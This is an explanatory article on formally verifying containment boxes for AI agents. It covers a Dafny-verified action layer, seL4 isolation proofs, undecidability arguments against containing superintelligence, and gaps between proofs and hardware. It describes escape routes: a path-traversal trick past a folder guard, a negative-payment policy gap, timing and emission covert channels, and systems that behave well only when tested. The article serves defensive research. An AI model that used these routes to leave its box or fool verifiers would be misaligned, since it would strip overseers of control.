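Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a minimalist framework that its developer advertises as 100 lines long. In PocketFlow, an agent's workflow is a graph of processing steps, and the model's chosen action determines which step comes next. The interface had four types of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps.

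They had language models write most of the formal material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired the proofs that failed. The researchers tested two workflows in four runs, one with an agent that reads files and one with an agent that looks up documents to answer questions. Every path through the two workflows passed, and Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The researchers then compiled the verified program to Python and fed it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

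This is good evidence that the method works at a small scale, and the effort required is tiny by the standards of formal verification. It is weaker evidence about production frameworks, which may have dozens of action types and more complicated logic. Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks such as LangChain as the next step.

For the file policy, PocketFlow's main lemma guarantees that every recorded file path starts with the workspace folder's path. The first folder guard described earlier had a proof of the same condition, and `/work/../keys/master` satisfied it. So the lemma would still hold if an agent read the master key through such a path. The key's safety depends on how the surrounding software resolves `..`, which a deployer would have to check separately.

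Moon and Varshney found another gap themselves. A language model that can see a program may write a specification that merely describes what the program already does, which proves nothing useful. To prevent this, they set up an information barrier, under which the model writes the safety property without seeing the program. For comparison, they also ran the system without the barrier. In both cases the result had to pass three checks before the final verification:

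- The specification must be valid Dafny and pass basic checks within 30 seconds.
- If the system strips the proof of its main content, verification must fail. A specification that accepts an empty proof demands nothing.
- If a language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof, verification must fail again.

The important safety property for the document-reading agent was that it read only approved documents, but the researchers' template had fields only for tool calls and approved tools. With the barrier, the model represented each document as a tool call, so the property "every tool call is approved" meant that every document was approved. Without the barrier, the model treated documents and tool calls as different things and left the list of tool calls empty at every step. The property was then vacuously true, meaning that it held only because there were no tool calls that could violate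 it. It passed all three checks and Dafny verified it, though it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

The checks missed this because they tested the proof's general structure, not whether each safety property applied to anything. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that the system can reach a state where the list isn't empty. That would catch this failure, but a machine-written property can apply to something and still be the wrong property. Ammann argues that as machines do more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those carefully. A proof checker makes it safe to accept proofs from an untrusted AI, but not specifications.

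### How the guarantee can fail and how to rank it

According to Moon and Varshney, a safety failure in a deployed system can come from three sources. The refinement proof may fail, a real effect may bypass the modeled interface, or the policy may omit something its writers meant to forbid. These roughly match the proof, coverage and policy premises. The first is the least worrying because Dafny rejects a failed proof, so the engineers find out before anyone runs the system.

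In the spending example, the policy would have a gap if the engineers had allowed *x* to be any whole number instead of a positive one. An agent could ask to pay −£50, and both machines would lower the total to −£50, even though the bank might ignore the request. The agent could then pay £150, bringing the recorded total to exactly £100. All three refinement conditions would still hold and the theorem would still be true, but the agent would have spent £150 of the owner's money.

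Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, because it depends only on whether the formal specification matches the running software. That is true of the theorem, but the practical risk can still grow, because a stronger system is better at finding any remaining mismatches. For example, Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw they cite, existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026, and it became more dangerous once somebody could find it.

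They also rank safety methods by the range of cases a guarantee covers. Each level in the table includes the cases covered by the level above it.

| Guarantee | Cases covered | Methods that Moon and Varshney place here |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Inputs that somebody tested | Adversarial testing, monitoring a model's reasoning, interpretability, AI control protocols (procedures for using a model that may be hostile), ordinary sandboxes |
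| Distributional | Inputs from a stated distribution | Training on human feedback or written principles, steering a model's internal activity |
| Universal | Every value of the action type | Containment verification |

The ranking is useful for comparing two guarantees of the same property, but it can mislead when the properties differ. A universal guarantee about file paths doesn't show whether an agent lies, while an ordinary test might catch it lying. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method's scope because those depend on what the output means, and they recommend combining the method with others.

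They arguably judge sandboxes too harshly. The products they have in mind, such as Docker and Firecracker, have had operational audits but no full formal proof. Sandboxing can do better than these products. In 2009, researchers had already proved a guarantee that holds whatever the boxed system does, though only for a lower layer of the box.

### A verified operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undo the security of everything else. A microkernel keeps this privileged part as small as possible and moves jobs such as controlling devices into ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a microkernel that has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly (instructions written almost directly for the processor).

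They proved functional correctness, which means that the C code always behaves as a higher-level specification allows. The proof uses the same step-by-step matching as R2, in two stages. An abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel should do, and a more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The researchers proved that the detailed specification refines the abstract one, and then that the C code refines the detailed one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification too.

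Like Moon and Varshney's method, this proof assumes nothing about the programs the kernel has to control. In the model, a user program may make any request and change any memory it can access in any way. Klein and colleagues describe these programs as possibly "benign, buggy, or malicious". As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop or is compromised by a maliciously constructed request, whatever the programs do. This eliminates whole classes of bugs that attackers commonly exploit.

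The proof was about 27 times as long as the code it verified. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 7,500 lines of verified C and a proof of 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. By 2015, after new features and further theorems, the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines.

Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumes the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches (small stores of recently used data) and the hardware all work correctly. They confined the proof to a single processor because proofs about programs that run at the same time are much harder. They also granted that a cynic could call this a proof that the code has precisely the same bugs as its specification. They answered that people are more likely to notice a mistake in the abstract specification, because it is a third of the size of the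 C code and uses simpler concepts.

Functional correctness doesn't by itself show that one program can't leak secrets to another. *seL4*, a 2013 paper by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, proves that the kernel prevents such leaks, given a division of the system into partitions and a policy stating which partitions may send information to which. The property proved is a version of the noninterference condition with release points that Rushby studied, and it holds for the 8,830 lines of C that the kernel had by then. The proof assumes that all the programs are malicious and working together, and that the attackers know the code and configuration of the whole system and lack only the contents of other partitions.

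This proof took about 51 person-months and 27,756 lines, compared with roughly 25 person-years for the original proof. Because the C code already provably followed the abstract specification, Murray and colleagues could prove the new result on that simpler specification and transfer it to the code. They estimate that this cut the effort by about a factor of ten.

Trying to prove the property also revealed ways to leak information. In seL4, a program gets access to an object through an unforgeable token, and the kernel deletes the object when its last token is deleted. So when a program deletes its own token, what the kernel does next depends on whether a program in another partition still has one, which creates a channel between the partitions. This surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The researchers closed the channel by storing a spare copy of every token that crosses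 a partition boundary in a place no program can reach, so that no program ever deletes the last one. They also had to add a scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slots, like the repaired lock in the earlier example.

The stated exclusions are serious for an AI box. The proof doesn't cover timing channels, including those from shared caches. A program can also overrun its slot slightly by making a request just before the slot ends, and another partition might notice the overrun. Murray and colleagues think modern commodity hardware can't fully prevent timing channels, so the realistic aim is to limit how much information they carry. The proof also requires trusted hardware in a physically secure place, a single processor and a correct initial setup. Programs must check devices for new data themselves, because the configuration turns off every interrupt (a signal that makes the processor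 pause its current task) except the timer's.

The proof also holds only if direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, is disabled. The graphics chips that run large AI models depend on it, so such a model couldn't run inside the configuration that Murray and colleagues verified. A developer could still run seL4 on a small separate computer between the AI model's machine and everything else. One partition would receive the AI model's messages, a second would check them, and only a third could send anything out. The proof would then help support the coverage premise for the checker's machine, since its formal model includes storage channels between partitions. It wouldn't cover the AI model's own machine, which might affect the outside in other ways.

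Researchers have removed some of the original assumptions. An automatic tool now verifies seL4's machine code when it is compiled at moderate optimization levels, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe further additions, including upper bounds on how long the kernel's operations take and a way to set up the system automatically. Reviewers still have to check the assembly code, startup code and cache handling carefully by hand.

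Ammann reports that in HACMS, a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. HACMS took place about a decade ago, before AI systems could find software flaws by themselves, but the result suggests that the assumptions behind these proofs can hold well enough for the theorem to matter outside the laboratory.

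Murray and colleagues write that security proofs fail when the logic is wrong, when the assumptions are unrealistic, or when the property proved is weaker than people thought or means something else. They regard errors of logic as a non-issue in practice, since a machine checked every step of their proof. They say the proof gave people much better evidence that the kernel was secure but, apart from the new scheduler and other small changes, did not make it more secure.

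### Narrow and wide interfaces

Together, these projects show that engineers can meet the proof premise for real code, even when the boxed program may do anything the interface allows. The strength of the resulting guarantee depends on how much the interface allows. Moon and Varshney write that a short list of specific actions gives a strong guarantee, while a general command line guarantees only that the system can do no more than the command line can.

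For example, while the spending agent can only pay one of three approved suppliers, the theorem limits the owner's loss to £100. If the owner also lets it send emails within the company, the layer can provably restrict the recipients and length of each message, but an email might persuade an accountant to make a much larger payment. The owner might then add an action that runs any text the agent supplies, even a whole program, as a command on the computer. If the layer accepts every command, it is still easy to prove that the agent takes only the listed actions, but one of those actions now covers almost everything a computer can do.

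The layer could try to accept only harmless commands. In general this requires predicting what an arbitrary program will do, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gets this right. A list of approved commands avoids the problem by rejecting everything else, including many harmless commands. The list must still be chosen carefully, because some commands that look harmless can run others. For example, the Unix command `find` searches for files but can also run a program on each file it finds.

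The developer can also move the boundary outward. A program in an seL4 partition can run any instructions, which makes its interface as wide as any command line, and the noninterference proof still holds. But the guarantee is coarser. The kernel can ensure that information leaves a partition only through a chosen channel, but it can't enforce a spending limit on messages that pass through that channel because it doesn't distinguish payments from other data.

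This is probably the only workable arrangement for the network-attacking model. Its developer can't test it with only four harmless actions, because the test requires a command line and computers to attack. The developer could put the model and its targets on an isolated network and try to prove that nothing leaves except a report of limited length. The proof would have to hold for every program the model might write during the test, and it wouldn't restrict what the report contains.

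## The argument that containment is undecidable

The proofs in the previous section limit what any program in the box can do, so they don't require predicting what a particular program will do. The best-known argument against containment, by Alfonseca and colleagues, is about prediction. They prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will harm people, and they conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The proof uses undisputed mathematics from 1936, but the conclusion about containment depends on much more than the proof.

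### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It's easy to see that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops and that one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. Other programs are much harder to judge. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unproven claim from 1742, is false.

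The halting problem asks for one algorithm that takes any program and any input and always works out, in finite time, whether the program stops on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in 1936 that there isn't one. To see why, suppose somebody has written such an algorithm, *Halt(p, i)*. They could then write a program called *Contrary*, which takes the text of a program *p* and does two things:

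1. It computes *Halt(p, p)*, which tells it whether *p* stops when given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, *Contrary* loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.

*Contrary* can be given its own text as input. If it then stops, *Halt* must have returned "no", which was wrong. If it loops forever, *Halt* must have returned "yes", which was also wrong. So no such algorithm exists, and the halting problem is undecidable.

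A question is undecidable when no single method gets every case right, but some cases can still be easy. For example, a program that counts to 10 clearly stops.

Turing proved his result for Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine, given a description of it. An ordinary laptop could do the same if it had unlimited memory.

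In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result by proving that any property depending only on a program's inputs and outputs is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. One such property is doubling the input. For any machine M and input *w*, we can write a new program that receives a number *y*, runs M on *w*, ignores the result and then returns 2*y*. The new program doubles its input if M stops on *w*, and otherwise never returns anything. A perfect checker for doubling would therefore solve the halting problem.

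Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, and these can be easy to check. It also does not cover trivial properties, which every program has or every program lacks, because a checker can give the same answer for every program without examining it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also stresses that the theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every program, but not an answer about a particular program.

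### The proof line by line

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a machine with a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They grant that somebody has a perfect definition of harm, so their result doesn't depend on the word being vague. They then define two functions:

- *Harm(R, D)* returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* will harm humans and FALSE otherwise.
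- *Control(R, D)* calls *Harm*. It blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

The proof also needs a program, *HaltHarm(T, I)*, which takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I* for it. *HaltHarm* first runs *T* on *I*. If that finishes, it runs *HarmHumans()*, a routine that harms humans and takes finite time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose *Harm* gives the right answer for every program and input.
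2. Then it gives the right answer for the program *HaltHarm* with the input *(T, I)*.
3. *HaltHarm* reaches *HarmHumans()* if and only if *T* stops on *I*.
4. Running *T* can't harm anyone, because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. Any harm must come from *HarmHumans()*.
5. So *Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))* returns TRUE if and only if *T* stops on *I*.
6. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So *Harm* can't exist.

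This result covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add a three-part assumption. The superintelligence's program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, its possible inputs must include every possible input to such a machine, and its programming language must contain *HarmHumans()*. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable or, as they put it in the abstract of the journal version, that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

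### What the steps assume

The six steps are valid. Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that any solution must simulate *R* in isolation, because a check for harm mustn't do harm itself. That doesn't follow, since a checker can read a program's text without running it. But the proof doesn't depend on this claim.

Step 4 matters much more for a box. *T* can be any program, including one far more intelligent than any human, and in the proof it counts as harmless while it runs because it is isolated. This is what the builder of a box wants to establish. All the harm in the proof comes from *HarmHumans()*, an operation that the surrounding machine makes available to the program. If the machine offers neither that operation nor any other way to do harm, then *Harm* is FALSE for every program on that machine, the property is trivial, and a checker can always print FALSE.

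A box-builder tries to prove a claim of this kind, that no program in the box can cause a forbidden event. If the claim holds, "causes no forbidden event" is trivially true of every program in that box, so there is no need to predict whether a particular program will cause one. Whether a real machine can be as isolated as the proof assumes a Turing machine to be is a separate question, which falls under the coverage premise.

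*Control* also has to decide before the program runs, which makes its task unnecessarily hard. Because *HarmHumans()* is an explicit operation, a guard can let the program run and block that call. If *T* never stops, the program never makes the call. The guard therefore prevents all the harm in the example without working out whether *T* stops. But it must recognise a harmful operation before allowing it, which is easy when the operation is explicitly labelled, as it is here, and much harder when the program acts only by sending emails.

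The assumption about superintelligence has a different weakness. A program may be able to simulate every Turing machine, but whether it harms anyone depends on what it does with its abilities. For example, a program that just simulates any machine it is given and displays the result can simulate a universal machine, yet a reader of its code can see that it never calls *HarmHumans()*. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, but this tells us very little about whether the man is dangerous.

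### Checkers that block too much

By the definition given earlier, a machine is containable only if some control strategy blocks all its harmful runs and allows all the others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a strategy that blocks every harmful run but also blocks some harmless ones. Such a strategy is sound but incomplete, and it can be very simple.

One example is a step limit. The checker runs *R* on *D* in isolation for at most 1,000 steps. If *R* finishes in that time without calling *HarmHumans()*, the checker allows the real run. Otherwise it blocks it. The checker always reaches an answer, because it never waits longer than 1,000 steps. It is sound because it has already watched the whole of every run that it allows, and a program without random choices does the same thing again when it gets the same input. (If the state of the world changes between the trial and the real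 run, the input is no longer the same and the checker has to start again.)

The table compares this checker with a perfect version of *Control* and with the guard that refuses the harmful call.

| Program | Harmful if unguarded? | Perfect *Control* | Step limit of 1,000 | Guard on *HarmHumans()* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers in 20 steps | No | Allows | Allows | Lets it finish |
| Calculates harmlessly for 5,000 steps | No | Allows | Blocks | Lets it finish |
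| *HaltHarm*, where *T* stops after 10 steps | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Refuses the call |
| *HaltHarm*, where *T* stops after 5,000 steps | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Refuses the call |
| *HaltHarm*, where *T* never stops | No | Allows | Blocks | Lets it run forever |

The step limit's only mistake is to reject some harmless programs. Raising the limit to 10,000 would let the second program through, but no limit would be high enough for the last one. An allowlist makes the same kind of mistake. One that accepts only programs whose text consists of approved operations would reject *HaltHarm* every time, including when *T* never stops.

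Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate a similar reply. They answer that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argue that solving problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change requires a program written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. Restrictions that make verification possible would therefore make a superintelligence useless for the work people want it to do.

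The objection is weaker against a box, because a box can restrict a program's effects without restricting its calculations. The seL4 proofs already cover user programs that may run any instructions. A boxed system could use any algorithm to model an epidemic, as long as it reported the results through the approved channel. The objection is somewhat stronger at that channel, because advice about an epidemic is useful only if someone acts on it.

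Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard prediction can be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks on its tape among all machines with the same number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. Whether an arbitrary machine is a busy beaver is undecidable. In 2016 people knew the maximum number of marks only for machines with up to four states. The best known five-state machine, found in 1989, wrote 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 others that nobody had proved would run forever. The six-state record was above 10<sup>18,267</sup> marks.

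An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, confirming that the 1989 machine is the champion. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is about machines of every size. It does weaken the illustration, because people dealt with every machine in a finite class by finding particular proofs for the difficult ones. Engineers who want to prove something about one box are in a similar position. But it took 35 years to confirm the champion among machines with only five states, so even when an answer exists, finding it may take too long for someone who needs it soon.

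Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that billions of programs run on connected machines with no formal guarantee, and that people are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't answer that question. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

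### Every program or one program

Yampolskiy gives the standard reply to arguments from Rice's theorem, which is that developers can design a particular AI with the properties they want rather than accept an arbitrary one "as if gifted to us by aliens". But he doubts this will help in practice. He notes that a top machine-learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people while its safety workshop draws at most 100, and infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building an early AGI. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance rises to about 9%. By this estimate, there is still a 91% chance that the first AGI will be, for the purposes of the theorem, an arbitrary program.

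These percentages are very rough, since workshop attendance is weak evidence of which company will build what. Boxes are meant for the pessimistic case. Even if the people who run the AI had no influence over its design, they can still choose the box. A proof about the box covers every program, so it holds regardless of who designed the one inside.

Choosing a particular AI helps only if the developer chooses one whose behaviour is easier to predict. *HaltHarm* is itself one fixed program, and all the difficulty comes from varying its input. Similarly, if a developer builds a single AI that will carry out any instruction, including "run this program and then do something harmful", no algorithm can predict the result for every instruction.

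Fox disputes the impossibility result on other grounds. He defines a contained machine as one that neither outputs classified information nor reveals it while computing. Two programs can give identical answers even if one briefly writes a secret on its tape, where an observer could read it, and then erases it. Containment in this sense depends on how a program computes as well as what it outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that the question remains open, though he suspects that containment is undecidable.

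Fox's definition is an improvement because it includes the covert channels that Lampson described, but it probably doesn't make a perfect checker possible. The proof with *HaltHarm* uses the halting problem directly, without Rice's theorem, and a similar program works against Fox's definition. The program would simulate *T* using an encoding that never spells out a secret, then print a secret if *T* stops. As long as such an encoding exists, deciding whether this program is contained means deciding whether *T* stops.

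### Machines that always halt

If the trouble comes from programs that may run forever, one response is to build only AI systems that always halt. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) proposes this. It assumes that somebody has written a judge function *J(i, o)*, which returns True if output *o* is an acceptable response to input *i*. Whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies *J* is undecidable. But developers can build as many provably acceptable systems as they like by starting with components that provably satisfy *J* and combining them in ways that preserve this property.

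An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. If its input has *L* bits, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. A prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each gives about 10<sup>2,408</sup> possibilities, so the question is decidable, but trying every input is infeasible. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the filter sends a stock reply that the judge is known to accept.

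The filter is itself a small box. It passes exactly the outputs the judge approves, so it is sound and complete relative to the judge. It can do this because it examines one finished output and doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

The halting problem returns when AI systems run in loops. A language model produces text one token at a time until it generates a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that it will generate the marker, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent runs the model inside another loop, which may also run forever. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the number of possibilities to be small enough to check, closer to 2<sup>80</sup> than to 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, with perhaps 32 final states so that human specialists can study each one.

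The system has to halt before a judge can assess its output. Halting matters less for containment. If the model runs forever and sends nothing, the filter has let nothing harmful through, although the silence might itself carry a signal to someone outside. A guarantee of halting is mainly useful for proving things about the AI and for getting an answer out of it.

Melo and colleagues grant that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge function. They also stress that a decidable question can still have an unfavourable answer, since a machine that always halts can be misaligned. With an agent, the judge may also miss harm because it evaluates one output at a time, and several outputs that are acceptable individually may do harm together.

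### Finite machines and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem remains even if machines are finite and always halt. He concedes that a verifier can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe by searching through all its possibilities. But he thinks a guarantee for an AGI must cover every finite configuration it might turn into, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general method can provide such guarantees.

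Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures, such as a network of finitely many computers. First-order logic can express statements about the objects in such a structure, for example "every computer is connected to at least one other". According to the theorem, no algorithm can list exactly the statements that hold in every finite structure, so none can decide whether a given statement is one of them.

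The proof turns each Turing machine M into a statement, φ<sub>M</sub>, that describes a complete record of a run of M. The record is a grid with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. The first row shows the starting position, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and some row shows M stopping. A finite grid can fit this description if and only if M stops. So "not φ<sub>M</sub>" holds in every finite structure if and only if M runs forever, and an algorithm that could recognise all statements that hold in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

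The theorem shows that finite hardware doesn't make universal verification possible, but it doesn't show that a box needs universal verification. A laboratory's box runs on particular machines with a particular amount of memory. The program inside may change constantly, but it stays within that one finite system unless it escapes or somebody installs new hardware. Undecidability also doesn't stop people from proving a specific statement about systems of every size. For example, a short proof shows that the spending guard described earlier works for any budget.

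Gumbau Mezquita's second argument is that verification can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, even for a fixed finite system. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve such a problem in a practical amount of time as it gets larger. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. A complete search would find the best move in every position, but no computer could finish it.

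From these two results he derives a trilemma. No verifier for such systems can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once, assuming that PSPACE problems have no fast general solution. A developer has to give up one of the three:

| Given up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | An allowlist of operations | Blocks some harmless programs |
| Tractability | A search through every state of one finite machine | May not finish in the lifetime of the universe |
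| Soundness | A set of tests that passes any program it can't fault | Misses some harmful programs |

Giving up completeness is a fairly easy choice for the designer of a box, because soundness is the point of the guarantee and an endless search is useless. The practical question is then how many harmless requests the box refuses.

The worst case may also never arise. PSPACE-hardness describes how difficulty grows across a family of problems, while a developer has one box and one specification and can design both to be easy to verify. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his result doesn't make every specification intractable. Verifying seL4 took years of human work, but it didn't require searching every state of the computer.

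### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's third argument concerns AI systems that modify their own code. Let *P* be a safety property and let Φ be a rule that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). He studies the set of programs whose safety status stays the same:

*PRESERVE = {x : x has P if and only if Φ(x) has P}*

He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell whether a program belongs to this set. The main conditions are that Φ depends only on what a program does and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under Φ". He infers that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a currently safe program will be safe, and that lasting certification is therefore possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

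That inference is too strong, as his own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a version that answers only when the input is 0. So if we know that a program is safe, we also know that its next version won't be. *PRESERVE* is undecidable here only because no algorithm can always tell whether the current version is safe.

Under other rules, the next version's safety is unpredictable. Suppose "safe" means answering 0 when the input is 0, and the next version does this exactly when the current version stops on input 1. Predicting whether the next version is safe then requires solving the halting problem, even if the current version is safe.

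But a developer can also choose a rule that preserves safety from one version to the next. For example, each new version might have to come with a proof of its safety, and a checker that never changes might refuse any version without one. The system could keep changing as long as it kept producing valid proofs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such requirements and objects that they block safe behaviour whose proof is too complex and make the system wait while the checker works. Both are real drawbacks, but neither stops the rule from preserving safety.

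### What reaches the box

A proof that a box is secure covers every program that could run inside it, including one that rewrites itself, provided that the program can't also rewrite the box. The proof covers *HaltHarm* too. The undecidability results limit what people can know about the system inside, which is a good reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on that knowledge.

Gumbau Mezquita has two further results that look more threatening. In one, a verifier inspects a finite number of a system's responses at each stage, and he constructs a system that behaves perfectly in those responses and badly in all the others. This is a sound warning against certifying an AI by testing it. A guard at the edge of a box is in a better position because every request has to pass through it, unless the system finds a way out that the designers didn't model.

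The other result is Gumbau Mezquita's argument that only an AGI can adequately supervise an AGI, so each supervisor needs another above it, without end. This may hold for a supervisor that has to understand everything the system does, but not for a guard that adds up payments or checks where a file path leads, because such a guard can be simple enough to verify completely.

Undecidability does affect the box in two ways. A box is itself made of software, so no algorithm can decide for every possible design whether it is secure. And by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, which could include the statement that a particular design is secure. Engineers can avoid both problems by choosing a design they can prove secure, but they can't expect to be able to determine whether the cloud platform they already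 use is secure.

The harm problem also returns when a permitted output is a program. Suppose the network-attacking model finds a flaw and its report includes a short program that demonstrates it. If somebody runs that program on a connected computer, the proof about the box no longer applies, and no general method can predict what the program will do. The laboratory could keep all code inside the box and lose the demonstration, or it could run the code only inside another box.

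## Where the proved model and the physical machine differ

A proof about a particular box is still possible despite the undecidability results, but it covers only what the formal model describes. A real computer also heats up, draws a varying current, takes measurable time for each step and emits weak radio signals. The coverage premise requires the model to include any of these effects that could matter outside the box.

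In the definition of noninterference, view(*w*) is what the outside observer O sees after the commands *w*. If the model counts only the characters on a screen, an observer with a stopwatch and an aerial could learn something closer to

*observed(w) = (view(w), times(w), emissions(w))*

where times(*w*) lists when each character appeared and emissions(*w*) covers heat, current and radio. The confined party C may provably be unable to change view(*w*) and still send messages by changing the times or the emissions.

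### The layers under a proof

Even a proof about view(*w*) depends on everything beneath the verified code.

| Layer | What it must do for the theorem to hold |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Produce machine code that does what the source code means |
| Kernel | Let programs affect each other only through the modelled channels |
| Firmware and start-up code | Load the right software and start it in the state that the proof assumes |
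| Processor and memory | Carry out each instruction as modelled, and keep stored data unchanged and private |
| Power and cooling | Keep the chip within its operating range, and carry no readable signal to an outsider |
| Radio and other emissions | Reach no receiver that could read them |

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists code that the seL4 kernel's proof assumes is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly in the Arm version and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that the hardware works, so its predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

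The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel. The Foundation writes of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, and the model leaves out timing.

Virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, causes a subtler problem because it can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The verifiers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify this by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. But the proof checker can't check whether their list of conditions is complete.

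There is also a gap above the kernel. The kernel provably follows its abstract specification, but nobody has proved that this specification matches the behavior described in seL4's reference manual for programmers (Sison 2026, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*). For example, a program may ask to receive a signal and then wait until another program sends one. Any number of other programs may call the kernel during the wait, and a proof about the first program must account for what has changed by the time it resumes. Sison's group has nearly finished the missing proofs for some of these cases.

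### Bugs in and around verified software

How much these assumptions matter in practice is partly an empirical question, and researchers have searched verified software for bugs.

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs to find differences. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

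One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler whose main parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. Testing found six bugs that produced wrong code in its front end, which nobody had verified. It found two more in the PowerPC version because the formal description of that processor left out a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch any number that was too big, and it did. About six CPU-years of testing found no bugs in the verified middle of the compiler, where every other compiler had some. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover some of the code where the front-end bugs had been.

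Yang and colleagues also mention a case from a real sandbox, Google's Native Client. While tidying up its C code, the programmers introduced an operation whose result the C standard leaves undefined. That allowed the compiler to turn a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. The programmers had assumed the machine code would keep every check in the source code. A proof about the source code alone would have missed this unless it also ruled out undefined operations.

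Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers, which have to stay consistent even if machines crash or messages arrive late. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, duplicated and reordered network messages, and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

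| Where the bugs were | Number | An assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A request arrives from the network in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool notices if the prover crashes |
| Specifications and test assertions | 2 | An assertion tests the property its author had in mind |
| The verified protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | None found |

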